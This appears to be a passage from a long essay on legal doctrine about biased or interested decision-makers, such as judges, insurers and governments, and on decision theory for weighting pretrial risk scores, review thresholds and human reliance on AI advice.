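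A federal appeals court applied these rulings to bail in *Caliste v. Cantrell* (2019). When a magistrate judge in New Orleans required a defendant to buy a commercial bail bond, 1.8% of the bond's value went to a fund for the court's expenses. The magistrate helped manage the fund, and the bond fees supplied between a fifth and a quarter of it. None of the money increased his salary, but the court held that the arrangement denied defendants a neutral judge.

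Experts can also have a stake in the decisions they make. Alabama's optometry board consisted entirely of optometrists in independent practice. The Alabama Optometric Association, a private professional body, filed charges with the board against optometrists who worked for a chain, Lee Optical. Nearly half of the state's optometrists worked for companies, so board members stood to gain customers if they revoked those optometrists' licences. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973) the Supreme Court accepted a lower court's finding that this interest disqualified the board from hearing the charges.

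*Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009) extended the grounds for disqualifying a judge to include possible gratitude. A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey to pay $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman spent $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, which was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined. Benjamin refused to step aside and joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that he should have withdrawn. Justice Kennedy asked whether the size and timing of the spending created a serious risk of bias, given how people ordinarily behave, and did not find that Benjamin was actually biased. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, listed 40 questions that this test left open, such as how much money is too much and how long a debt of gratitude lasts.

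English courts also assess the risk of bias from an outside observer's point of view. A judge with a financial interest in a case must withdraw automatically. In *Dimes* (1852), the Lord Chancellor had ruled for a canal company in which he owned shares. The House of Lords set the ruling aside, although nobody supposed that the shares had influenced him. For other kinds of bias, courts follow *Porter v Magill* (2001) and ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. In that case, an auditor had found that leaders of Westminster council sold homes in marginal wards to win votes. He had announced his provisional findings at a televised press conference. Lord Hope thought the press conference was self-promotion but did not think an informed observer would infer bias from it.

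The observer test serves public confidence as well as accuracy. Daly's *Administrative Law Values III* quotes a distinction between impartiality, the way a tribunal approaches its cases, and independence, the structure that secures impartiality and lets the public see it. A judge with a fixed salary and a secure job may still be prejudiced, but the people before her have less reason to suspect it.

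### When courts presume honesty

Courts are much more reluctant to disqualify officials who have no money at stake. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board investigated a doctor and then planned to hold its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence. He argued that people who had already investigated him could not judge him fairly. The Supreme Court presumed that officials who decide cases are honest. It held that the doctor had to show a real risk of bias to overcome that presumption, and that the board's dual role as investigator and judge was not enough.

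Many American agencies both bring cases and judge them. Federal law generally separates the staff who investigate and prosecute from the staff who judge, but it exempts the heads of the agency, who may rule on cases they told their subordinates to bring. The Supreme Court feared that a ban on combining these functions would end too many procedures that worked well. That is a practical reason to allow the combination, but it is not evidence that an official who approved the charges can set that decision aside when judging the case.

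Prosecutors have even more freedom. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), a Labor Department official had fined a restaurant company for breaking child labor laws, and the department could use the money to cover its enforcement costs. The Court refused to apply the *Tumey* standard because the official was acting like a prosecutor. The company could get a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge, who had no interest in the money and cut the penalty sharply. The penalties also made up less than 1% of the budget of the office that collected them, and no official's pay depended on them. The Court left open the possibility that a prosecutor's financial interest could be too large.

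*Jerrico* and *Ward* are consistent only if the first decision in *Jerrico* was really an accusation. If the judge had been required to defer to the official's figure, the official would have been acting partly as a judge himself, and his office's interest in the money would have mattered more. Similarly, a prosecutor at the detention hearing may argue one-sidedly for jailing the man, provided that the judge does not treat the prosecutor's view as neutral advice.

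### An insurer that decides and pays

Courts are most explicit about deferring less to a possibly partial decision-maker in cases about workplace benefits. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most of these benefits in the United States. Under *Firestone* (1989), a court considers a refused claim afresh unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to decide who qualifies. If it does, the court asks only whether the administrator abused that discretion. An employer can therefore obtain deferential review by writing this discretion into the plan.

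Wanda Glenn, who worked for the retailer Sears, had a severe heart condition. MetLife insured Sears' disability plan and also decided the claims. It paid her benefits for 24 months and sent her to a law firm for help applying for federal disability benefits. A federal administrative law judge found that she could not do any job that existed in significant numbers. MetLife received three-quarters of the backdated federal payment, and the lawyers received the rest. MetLife then refused her further benefits under a similar test in the plan, because it thought she could do full-time sedentary work.

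The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Glenn in *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008). Justice Breyer's majority opinion first found that MetLife had a conflict of interest because it would have to pay any claim it accepted. MetLife reasonably replied that an insurer known for refusing good claims would lose business. Breyer answered that an employer buys this insurance for its employees, and so may care more about low rates than about accurate decisions.

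He did not want the conflict to lead judges to decide every such claim afresh. By one estimate, plans covered by ERISA refused health claims from 1.9 million people a year, while the federal courts received about 257,500 civil cases of all kinds in 2007. So judges still review these decisions deferentially, and they weigh the conflict as one factor in deciding whether the insurer abused its discretion. It can decide the case when the other factors are closely balanced.

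The conflict counts for more if the circumstances suggest that it probably affected the decision, for instance because the insurer has a history of biased claims handling. It counts for less, "perhaps to the vanishing point", if the insurer has taken active steps against bias. Breyer's examples were walling off claims staff from people concerned with the company's finances and penalising inaccurate decisions whichever side they benefit. Penalties in both directions matter because staff who are penalised only for paying too much will learn to refuse claims.

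The other factors also counted against MetLife. It relied on one doctor's report that Glenn could work, played down more detailed reports that she could not, and failed to give its own experts all the evidence. It had also gained financially twice, first when Glenn persuaded the government that she could not work and again when MetLife decided that she could.

Three other justices wrote separately. Roberts agreed that Glenn should win, but would have considered the conflict only if there was evidence that it had affected the refusal. He thought MetLife's mistakes were an abuse of discretion by themselves and saw no reason to add "an extra dollop of weight" for the conflict. Scalia, dissenting, drew on the law of trusts and argued that a conflict matters only as evidence of an improper motive. He wrote that a reasonable decision is reasonable whoever makes it. Otherwise, a trustee without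 a conflict could choose either of two reasonable options, while one with a conflict would have to choose the one that cost it money. Kennedy accepted the majority's framework, but would have sent the case back so that MetLife could show what safeguards it had, because it had no notice before the ruling that they would matter.

The rules lead to different results in a close case. Suppose an insurer refuses a claim on evenly balanced evidence, has no safeguards against bias, and leaves no evidence of its motive. The conflict of interest can decide the case in the claimant's favor under the majority's rule, but the insurer wins under Roberts' or Scalia's rule.

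Judges cannot always tell from the file whether a decision was reasonable, which weakens Scalia's argument. The insurer usually assembles the file, and MetLife shows how selectively an insurer can use the evidence. A conflict gives a judge a reason to look for what is missing, and the insurer is better placed than the claimant to know whether money influenced the result. But Scalia and Roberts are right that the majority gave judges very little idea of how much weight to give a conflict, and Breyer admitted that he was not offering detailed instructions.

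### The discount in two recent cases

Two 2026 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, show how little a conflict of interest can matter. Neither is binding precedent. In *R. R. v. California Physicians’ Service* (2026), Blue Shield had refused to pay for a young man's stay at a residential mental-health centre, which it considered medically unnecessary. Because Blue Shield both decided claims and paid them, the court described its deference to the insurer as "tempered by skepticism". But it gave the conflict no effect, because the family had offered no evidence that the conflict influenced the refusal and Blue Shield had hired an independent doctor to review the appeal.

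Judge Paez, dissenting, said that the majority had applied no skepticism. Four professionals who had treated the patient for years had written in support of his stay. Blue Shield said a less intensive hospital programme would be enough, but did not acknowledge that he had already tried one and been discharged on the third day. The majority also based its result on the centre's own records, nearly all of which it read as showing that he did not meet the criteria. Still, it asked the family for proof that the conflict had done harm, which is closer to Roberts' rule than to Breyer's. Breyer had also said that courts should not create special burdens of proof for this kind of conflict.

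The claimant did better in the Ninth Circuit's *Roggenkamp v. Morgan Stanley Medical Plan* (2026). The court found no conflict of interest, since Cigna decided the claim but Morgan Stanley, the employer, paid for the plan. It still held that Cigna had abused its discretion when it refused to approve an operation to replace two spinal discs. In every letter, Cigna had repeated the same short statement that there were not enough studies, citing an internal policy that excluded the operation. It never applied the plan's own definition of an experimental treatment, which did not automatically exclude the operation. The court ordered Cigna to reconsider the claim under that definition.

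The finding that Cigna had no conflict is questionable. Cigna was not spending its own money, but a claims administrator has a reason to please the employer that hires it, and Breyer had recognised in *Glenn* that an employer's interest can affect its choice of insurer. A vendor whose fee depends on how much its software saves an agency has a more obvious incentive of this kind. The court asked only whether the same company both decided and paid, a test that misses such incentives.

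Courts also consider who wrote the criteria an insurer applies. In *K.K. v. Premera*, the Ninth Circuit (2025) accepted an insurer's use of published care criteria. It cited an earlier description of the criteria as based on 16,000 medical sources and written by independent companies with no financial interest in whether patients were admitted to hospital. An independent author removes one source of partiality, but the insurer still chooses which criteria to use and how to apply them to a patient.

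### When a state cancels its own promise

Courts sometimes discount the judgment of an elected legislature. The US Constitution restricts states' power to undermine contracts, but when a state changes contracts between private parties, judges usually defer to its view that the change was reasonable and necessary. In *United States Trust v. New Jersey* (1977), the state had changed a contract of its own. New York and New Jersey had promised investors in 1962 that their shared port authority would limit its spending on passenger railways, which lost money. In 1974, during an energy crisis, both states repealed the promise to spend more on public transport.

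The Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the repeal was unconstitutional. Justice Blackmun wrote that complete deference was inappropriate because the state's own interest was at stake, and that a government "can always find a use for extra money". The Court could hardly disqualify the legislature, since nobody else could pass the state's laws, so it asked whether the states could have achieved their aim by a less drastic change. It decided that they could. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought that states would keep their promises anyway because they need to borrow again. His argument resembles MetLife's about losing customers, and it has the same weakness. A state under enough pressure may decide that the money it saves now is worth more than its reputation with lenders.

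### The presumption of regularity

Courts usually presume that officials do their jobs properly. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, explains that they ordinarily trust an agency's account of the process it followed, the records it relied on and its reasons. A challenger normally needs clear evidence to overcome this presumption of regularity. Gavoor and Platt, in *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity*, call the presumption imprecise and find that courts apply it in varying ways. It also serves a purpose unrelated to officials' honesty, since, as Lawfare points out, it lets judges avoid political confrontations with the executive that they might lose.

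In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to accept an official explanation that did not fit the evidence. The Commerce Secretary said he wanted to ask about citizenship on the census to help enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that he had decided to add the question before looking for a reason. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that review was deferential, but that judges were "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Justice Thomas hoped that people would come to see the ruling as an aberration.

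Since early 2025, many judges have withheld the presumption of regularity from the Trump administration. By November 20, 2025, Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) listed more than 60 cases in which courts distrusted the government's information or statements, up from more than 35 two months earlier. Just Security put the total at 90 by March 2026. One judge, considering a request to seal an entire criminal case, wrote that "high deference is out; trust, but verify is in". Another refused to presume regularity in the government's treatment of Harvard because the government's conduct was so unusual.

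These numbers show that the change is widespread, but they do not give a rate, because the list leaves out cases in which judges took the government at its word. Higher courts can also reverse some of the rulings on it. Individual cases show the practical consequences more clearly. In February 2026, for example, a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed challengers to look for evidence beyond the agency's own record.

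The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. By law he could remove her only "for cause". He said he had reason to believe she might have made false statements on mortgage documents, and the government argued that no court could review his decision. On June 29, 2026, the Court left in place an order that kept her in office while the case continued. Roberts, for a majority of five, wrote that courts could review whether there was cause, because otherwise any past misstep could become a pretext for replacing a governor with someone the president preferred. He also repeated the line about naiveté.

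Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* interprets *Cook* as permission to examine a president's motives, though it acknowledges a narrower reading on which the Court only set a high bar for "cause". The narrower reading is safer, because the Court decided the application on the ground that Cook had received no proper notice of the evidence and no chance to answer it, and did not decide whether the accusation was a pretext. But the majority also warned about pretexts, which it would have had no need to do if it considered itself bound to accept the president's reasons, and Thomas objected in dissent that precedent required the Court to presume those reasons valid.

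Courts trusted the government less in these cases for a different reason than they deferred less to MetLife in *Glenn*. MetLife had a conflict of interest because of how the plan worked, before it had decided any claims. The government started with the courts' trust and lost some of it when judges found its statements false or its reasons contrived. A bad record is better evidence of partiality than an incentive alone, but judges can use it only after earlier decisions have harmed someone who then challenged them in court.

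### Is impartiality worth what it costs?

Vermeule (2012) argues in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* that the old maxim "no one should be judge in his own case" is a misleading half-truth. In his view, impartiality is one value among several, and the people who design institutions often have good reason to sacrifice some of it.

Sometimes no impartial body exists. If courts do not decide the limits of their own power, legislatures will decide the limits of legislative power. When federal judges sue over cuts to judicial pay, every judge who could hear the case has an interest in it, so the Supreme Court lets judges hear it anyway. In other cases an impartial decision-maker is available, but the people who know most about the subject often have a stake in it, and the Court in *Withrow* did not want to lose their expertise. Independence can also conflict with impartiality. The framers of the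 US Constitution let members of Congress set their own salaries, partly because they feared that the states would control Congress if they paid its members. Vermeule concludes that pointing to a conflict of interest is never enough, and that one must also ask whether it can be avoided and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

The difficulty of removing a decision-maker's partiality explains much of the case law. Paying the mayor in *Tumey* a fixed salary would have cost little and lost no expertise. Replacing the New Jersey legislature was impossible, and taking claims away from every insurer with a conflict would have transformed the whole benefits system. *Gibson* fits less easily, because the courts found the board members unfit to judge even though they were experts. But Alabama could have found the same expertise in optometrists without that financial interest. Expertise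 is a strong reason to defer to a partial decision-maker only if the knowledge is unavailable elsewhere.

A practical weakness of Vermeule's approach is that interested people tend to overstate how much others need them. Legislators who draw their own electoral districts say they know the communities best. Some do, but they also know which boundaries will get them re-elected. Vermeule accepts that the balancing is impressionistic and that nobody can specify the weights precisely. Scalia and Roberts criticized the majority's rule in *Glenn* on similar grounds.

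Vermeule's argument is also mainly about who should decide, not how far a reviewing court should trust the decision. Even if it is sensible to let insurers handle claims because they can do so cheaply and in huge numbers, a judge need not accept a doubtful refusal that a claimant challenges in court. Judges who discount the insurer's decision for possible partiality can still draw on its knowledge, and they add scrutiny only where someone contests the decision. This answers Vermeule better than insisting on impartiality everywhere, provided that judges actually apply the discount.

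One of Vermeule's examples shows why the stakes matter here too. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, players often call their own lines because referees cost too much, but organisers bring in referees for the final rounds. He observes that blatantly self-serving calls become more common as an unrefereed match goes on. When more depends on each decision, the temptation to cheat grows, and so does the value of paying for someone neutral. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to let someone who may be partial decide whether to jail a man who has not had a trial.

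## How much weight does decision theory give a score?

Breyer admitted in *Glenn* that he was not telling judges exactly how much a conflict of interest should count. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, can be more exact if someone supplies the numbers. It splits the judge's problem at the detention hearing in two. She has to estimate how likely the man is to miss his hearing, and a score can help with that. She also has to decide how high that probability must be to justify jail, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, not on the score.

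### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the man will miss his hearing if the judge releases him. If she jails him, she makes a false positive with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of jail is (1 − p) × C(FP), where C(FP) is the cost of a false positive. If she releases him, the expected cost is p × C(FN), where C(FN) is the cost of a false negative. Jail is the better choice when the second figure is larger than the first, and rearranging gives the threshold:

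p* = C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

A judge should jail a defendant only if p, the probability that he would miss his hearing if released, is above a threshold p*. If jailing him needlessly is as bad as releasing him and having him miss the hearing, p* is 50%. If needless jail is four times as bad, p* is 80%.

The formula can also be used to infer from a cutoff how bad a decision-maker considers each kind of mistake. The county in the running example recommends detention for every score above 4 and has never said how it weighs the two mistakes. Suppose that 35% of released people with a score of 5 miss a hearing. A county that jails everyone with that score is acting as if a missed hearing were nearly twice as bad as needless jail, since 0.65 / 0.35 is about 1.9. That is hard to defend, because a missed hearing is easier to put right than needless jail.

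The formula assumes that jail reliably prevents the missed hearing and that a correct decision does no harm. The second assumption favors detention. Jailing a man who would have missed his hearing still takes away his liberty and costs the county money, so a judge who counts these harms will need a higher threshold for detention.

### Standards of proof as thresholds

Courts set thresholds of this kind long before they had scores. *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old boy in New York. A judge had found that he stole $112 from a woman's purse, and the state could confine him until he was 18. New York required only a preponderance of the evidence, which means the charge had to be more likely true than not. The judge acknowledged that the evidence might not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a child in this position is entitled to that higher standard.

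Justice Harlan, concurring, explained why in terms close to the formula's. A court can only believe that something probably happened, and the standard of proof sets how confident it must be. Under a lower standard, courts free fewer guilty people but convict more innocent ones, so the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors. In a suit over money, the threshold is 50% because a mistake in the claimant's favor is as bad as one in the defendant's. A conviction requires much greater confidence because convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one. Harlan cited a 1968 article by Kaplan that applied decision theory to the subject.

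The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for convicting is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 0.91. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* cautions that nobody treats the ratio as exact. Read this way, the ratio also doesn't determine how many of each error a court will make. A court that convicts only above 0.91 might free two guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, or fifty, depending on how strong the prosecutors' cases are.

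"Clear and convincing evidence" lies between these standards. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required it before a state could commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely, because of the weight of the person's interest in liberty. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Court required it before a state could permanently end parents' rights over their children. New York had been doing this on a preponderance of the evidence, although it demanded stronger proof for a traffic violation. The five-justice majority reasoned that wrongly refusing to end the parents' rights would usually leave the child in an uneasy status quo, while wrongly ending them would destroy a family permanently.

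The Court said that the standard of proof should depend on how permanent the loss is as well as how serious. Yet it required less proof for this irreversible loss than for finding a child delinquent, which a state can at least partly undo. It explained that parental-rights cases often depend on psychiatric testimony and on matters such as a lack of affection, which are hard to prove to near certainty. The formula doesn't take difficulty of proof into account. If the harms from each kind of error put the threshold at 90% and the evidence rarely supports a probability above 80%, following the formula means leaving nearly every family alone. A county would be reasoning as the Court did if it lowered its detention threshold because its score never puts anyone's chance of missing a hearing as high as 90%.

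*Santosky* also required courts to set the standard of proof in advance for a whole class of cases, so that everyone knows how the risk of error is shared. This fits the formula, where the threshold depends on the type of decision and only the probability varies from person to person.

*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) objects that comparing the costs of mistakes case by case leaves out their effects on the system as a whole. It argues that, with these effects counted, a strong preference for false acquittals over false convictions helps innocent defendants less than people assume and may even harm them. The same could happen with detention if a county raised its threshold, because prosecutors might respond by filing more serious charges. The formula assumes that everyone else's behavior stays fixed, so a county that adopts a new threshold needs to watch how others respond.

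### How people weigh the two errors

Most Americans do not share Blackstone's view. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) reports national surveys of more than 12,000 people, in which a majority rated false convictions and false acquittals as equally bad and a sizeable minority thought false acquittals were worse. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* describes newer work on these attitudes by Garrett, Mitchell and two colleagues.

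*AI, Error Aversions & Defending Due Process* (Garrett, 2025) reports that 64% of women considered false convictions and false acquittals equally bad, while 20% thought a false conviction worse and 16% a false acquittal. Among men, the figures were 48%, 32% and 20%. Only about a quarter of these roughly 6,400 people shared the law's view that a false conviction is worse.

Taken literally, "equally bad" implies a threshold of 50%, so that a jury should convict anyone who is even slightly more likely guilty than not. Few respondents can have meant that. Many probably meant that both mistakes are terrible, which reveals little about how they would trade one against the other. The surveys also asked about convictions, not about jail before trial. Still, they are good evidence that software developers have no agreed cost ratio to look up. Whoever sets a threshold is choosing between values that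 people dispute, and more data about who misses hearings will not settle that dispute.

### Combining a score with one's own judgment

Suppose the county has used its records to convert each score into a probability, and the judge has formed her own estimate before looking at it. Both estimates are sometimes wrong. Let s_h be the typical size of the judge's errors and s_a the typical size of the score's (in statistical terms, their standard deviations). The score may also be biased, meaning that it runs too high or too low across the board, and t is the judge's uncertainty about how large that bias is. If she puts a weight w on the score and the rest on her own view, the expected squared error of the result is w²(s_a² + t²) + (1 − w)²s_h², provided that the errors are independent. The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

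w = s_h² / (s_h² + s_a² + t²)

If the judge is typically off by 20 percentage points and the score by 10, and nobody suspects the score of bias, then s_h = 0.20, s_a = 0.10 and t = 0. The weight on the score is 0.04 / 0.05, or 80%. Now suppose bias could easily make the score 20 points too high or too low, so that t = 0.20. The weight falls to 0.04 / 0.09, or 44%.

That can change the result. If the score puts the man's risk at 60% and the judge puts it at 30%, the first weight gives a combined estimate of 54% and the second gives 43%. With a threshold of 50%, he goes to jail under the first weight and goes home under the second, although nobody has shown that the score is biased. Allowing for its possible bias makes the score slightly less accurate than the judge, but it still deserves nearly half the weight, because a second opinion from a somewhat worse source is useful as long as its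 errors are independent.

A known bias doesn't reduce the weight a score deserves. If the county learns that its score runs 10 points too high, it can subtract 10 points and give the score the same weight as before. Only the uncertainty that remains belongs in t. When a vendor profits from harsh results, an agency may know the direction of the bias but not its size. It should then subtract its best guess and also give the score less weight. Testing the score against outcomes reduces t, so an agency can rely on a score more after measuring its bias, even if the bias turns out to be large.

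The errors are often not independent. The judge and the score both use the man's criminal record, so if a clerk has wrongly recorded a missed hearing, both estimates will be too high. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the formula becomes:

w = (s_h² − ρs_h s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² + t² − 2ρs_h s_a)

The table applies it to the same numbers.

| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty about bias (t) | Weight on the score | Typical error of the combined estimate |
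|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 9 points |
| 0 | 0.20 | 44% | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 43% | 16 points |

Correlation moves weight towards the more accurate source and makes combining the two less useful. In the third row the judge adds nothing, so the county would do as well using the score alone. Correlation also makes agreement less reassuring, because both estimates may contain the same mistake. A judge who sees the score before forming her own view creates correlation, and if she then averages her view with the score, she counts it twice.

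These formulas treat errors as equally likely in both directions, which cannot be true of a probability close to 0 or 100%, and in practice nobody knows s_h or t precisely. The formulas are therefore more useful for showing which facts should change the weight than for computing it to the nearest point.

### Stakes and the value of checking

The overall size of the stakes does not affect these results. If both mistakes become ten times as harmful, the factor of ten cancels out of the threshold, and the weights depend only on how accurate the judge and the score are. Raising the stakes of both mistakes equally is therefore not in itself a reason for an official to rely less on a score.

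Higher stakes make checking a score more worthwhile. Suppose an agency follows a score that is wrong in 10% of cases, and it could pay a caseworker $50 to review each case. She corrects 40% of the wrong decisions, or 4 in every 100 cases, but wrongly changes 1% of the right ones, or 0.9 in every 100. Review therefore prevents a net 3.1 errors per 100 cases and costs $5,000, so it is worth paying for if an average error costs more than about $1,600. If an error costs $10,000, each $50 review prevents an average of $310 in losses.

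Now suppose that she wrongly changes 5% of the correct decisions. She still corrects 4 errors per 100 cases but adds 4.5, so review does harm at any stakes, and the harm grows with the stakes. If an error costs $100,000, each review loses $500 on average, on top of the fee. The more accurate the score, the more accurate a reviewer must be to improve on it. If the score were wrong in only 2% of cases, even the first caseworker would do harm, because she would correct 0.8 errors per 100 cases and add 0.98.

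This is the arithmetic behind the *Mathews* test. It offers a justification for why American courts consider the stakes when deciding what hearing someone should get, since a hearing is a check. Close review by a court is also a check, so the argument supports England's anxious scrutiny too, provided judges correct more mistakes than they introduce. A court that doubts it can improve on an expert's decision, as in *Parham*, has a reason to hold back even when liberty is at stake.

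Checking can also change the weight on the score. If the stakes lead the judge to spend an hour on the case instead of five minutes, and she cuts her typical error from 20 points to 10, the weight on an unbiased score falls from 80% to 50% because she now knows more.

### When the stakes matter directly

Higher stakes rarely make both kinds of error worse by the same proportion. If the man's trial moves from two weeks away to six months, jailing him needlessly becomes much worse, while a missed hearing is about as bad as before. If a false positive, here needless jail, is now three times as bad, a threshold of 50% rises to 75%. Much of what people mean by "high stakes" is this kind of asymmetry, and the formula accounts for it as long as the agency updates its estimates of the harm from both errors.

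An irreversible decision gives up the chance to decide later with better information, so the judge should add the value of that chance to C(FP). If she releases the man and he misses a check-in with court staff, she can still detain him. Once she has jailed him, she will not get that kind of evidence. If release might lead to a killing, however, irreversibility also counts against release.

The harm from a loss can also grow faster than the loss itself. A Dutch family that suddenly owed the tax authority €30,000 was probably more than ten times as badly off as one that owed €3,000. An agency that measures its errors in money will therefore underestimate the harm done by the largest ones. Economists use the term risk aversion for a preference for avoiding large losses even when doing so makes the average outcome worse.

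Risk aversion also gives an agency a reason to reduce the weight itself. A score's random errors roughly cancel out over thousands of cases, but its bias shifts every case in the same direction. An agency that wants above all to avoid a disaster should therefore give a possibly biased score less weight than the formula does, and the bigger the potential disaster, the more it should reduce the weight. This helps only if the judges and caseworkers it relies on instead don't share a bias of their own.

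### Advisers with aims of their own

The bias discussed so far has been accidental, but an adviser who wants a particular result will slant the advice on purpose and adjust to whatever discount the listener applies. Crawford and Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

Suppose a prosecutor knows exactly how strictly the court should supervise a defendant, on a scale from 0 to 100, while the judge knows only that every level is equally likely. The judge wants the right level, and the prosecutor wants 10 points more. If she took his figure at face value, he would add 10 to the right level, and if she subtracted 10 to correct for that, he would add 20, so no exact figure from him is credible.

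He can still credibly tell her something vague, such as whether the right level is below or above 30. She then chooses the middle of the range, 15 or 65. When the right level is exactly 30 he wants 40, which is equally far from both, so he prefers to say "low" when the right level is below 30 and "high" when it is above. He has no reason to lie, but she doesn't learn most of what he knows. The further apart their aims are, the less he can convey, and once he wants 25 points or more above the right level, nothing he says is informative.

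Dessein asked in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) when someone receiving advice would do better to hand the decision to the adviser. If the judge lets the prosecutor decide, she always ends up 10 points from the right level. If she decides on his vague advice, she is typically off by about 18 points, and if she ignores him, by about 29. She therefore does best to let him decide, despite his slant. She would do better to decide alone only if he wanted more than 29 points extra. This would still be true if every mistake did ten times as much harm. Political scientists call the general principle of delegating more to agents who share one's aims the ally principle. Dessein added that the less one knows, the more disagreement one should tolerate.

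This is an argument for deferring to a mildly partial expert, and it roughly matches court practice, since courts still defer to insurers but disqualify a mayor who keeps the fines. But it depends on the strong assumptions that the adviser knows the truth, that the judge knows how biased he is, and that she cannot check anything he says. In *Glenn* the judges could read the medical reports, so they did not have to choose between trusting MetLife and guessing.

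A human adviser can exaggerate to compensate when a judge discounts their advice, but a published point table has a fixed bias that researchers can measure and users can subtract. This advantage disappears if the vendor keeps the formula secret or can revise it whenever an agency starts discounting the results.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

An agency can review some cases and not others. In 1970 C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out when such a machine should leave a character unclassified. His rule, known as the reject option, is to do this whenever the expected loss from classifying the character is greater than the loss from leaving it unclassified.

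Suppose a human review costs $50 and always finds the right answer, and either kind of mistake costs $1,000. If p is the probability that leaving someone alone is a mistake, leaving them alone has an expected cost of p × $1,000, which is more than $50 when p is above 5%. Acting against them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $1,000, which is more than $50 when p is below 95%. A person should therefore review every case between 5% and 95%. If either mistake costs $10,000 instead, that range widens to between 0.5% and 99.5%. Raising both error costs by the same factor doesn't change the threshold for acting, but it reduces the number of cases a machine should settle alone.

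Reviewers' errors limit the range. If they are wrong in 10% of the cases they see, the range is 15% to 85% when a mistake costs $1,000. It approaches 10% to 90% as the stakes rise but never becomes wider, because beyond those points the score is more reliable than the reviewer.

The rule needs a calibrated score, one whose probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. A county using the PSA would first have to convert its ranks into probabilities. A high-confidence score can also be wrong about an unusual person. If the man missed both hearings because he was in hospital, the score will not flag his case as doubtful, since it doesn't take the hospital stay into account. An agency that uses the reject option therefore also needs to let people ask for a review themselves.

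### Measuring reliance

Judging whether officials rely too much on a score requires a definition of over-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the conventional definitions, under which accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. It also describes newer measures that compare people's decisions before and after they see the recommendation, such as how often those who started out wrong switched to correct advice.

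Under the conventional definition, a person over-relies on a score whenever she follows it and it turns out to be wrong. If a score is right 80% of the time and a judge has nothing better to go on, she should follow it, yet by this definition she over-relies in the 20% of cases where the score is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead define reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when it disagrees with their own prediction. They compare a real person with an ideally rational one who has the same information, and divide the real person's loss relative to this benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

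A judge's reliance on a score can look about right even when she would decide better by always following it. Suppose she and the score disagree about 100 people, and the score is right about 60 of them. If she follows it 60 times, her reliance matches the score's accuracy. But if she picks those 60 cases at random, she will be correct in only 52 of the 100 on average, compared with 60 if she followed the score every time.

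Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations made them rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A warning to trust the AI less would therefore have helped much less than a way to tell which of its answers were doubtful. The estimates of ideal performance are probably too high, because the main method treats patterns in a limited set of answers as if a rational person could have known them in advance. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method.

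In another of the experiments, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The AI's help made them more accurate when they gave a probability, but made little difference when they answered yes or no. Someone who answers yes or no has to estimate the risk and choose a threshold in a single step, so a county might get better decisions by asking the judge for her estimate first.

### What would the intervention change?

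The threshold formula assumed that acting prevents the harm. Jail almost always stops a defendant from missing a hearing, but cash bail may not. Suppose two people each have a 40% risk of arrest if the court releases them without bail. Bail would reduce the first person's risk to 10% and the second's to 38%. Both would get the same risk score, but the court has little reason to impose bail on the second.

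*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting defendants into four groups by what would happen with and without bail. "Safe" defendants would not be rearrested either way, and "hopeless" ones would be rearrested either way. "Preventable" defendants would be rearrested only without bail, and "backlash" defendants only with it. An ordinary risk score predicts only what happens without bail, so it cannot separate preventable cases from hopeless ones, or safe cases from backlash. A triage score would estimate the chance that a person belongs to each group, and the court would assign a value to each decision for each group. That value can include regret, an extra penalty for imposing bail on someone who would not have been rearrested without it.

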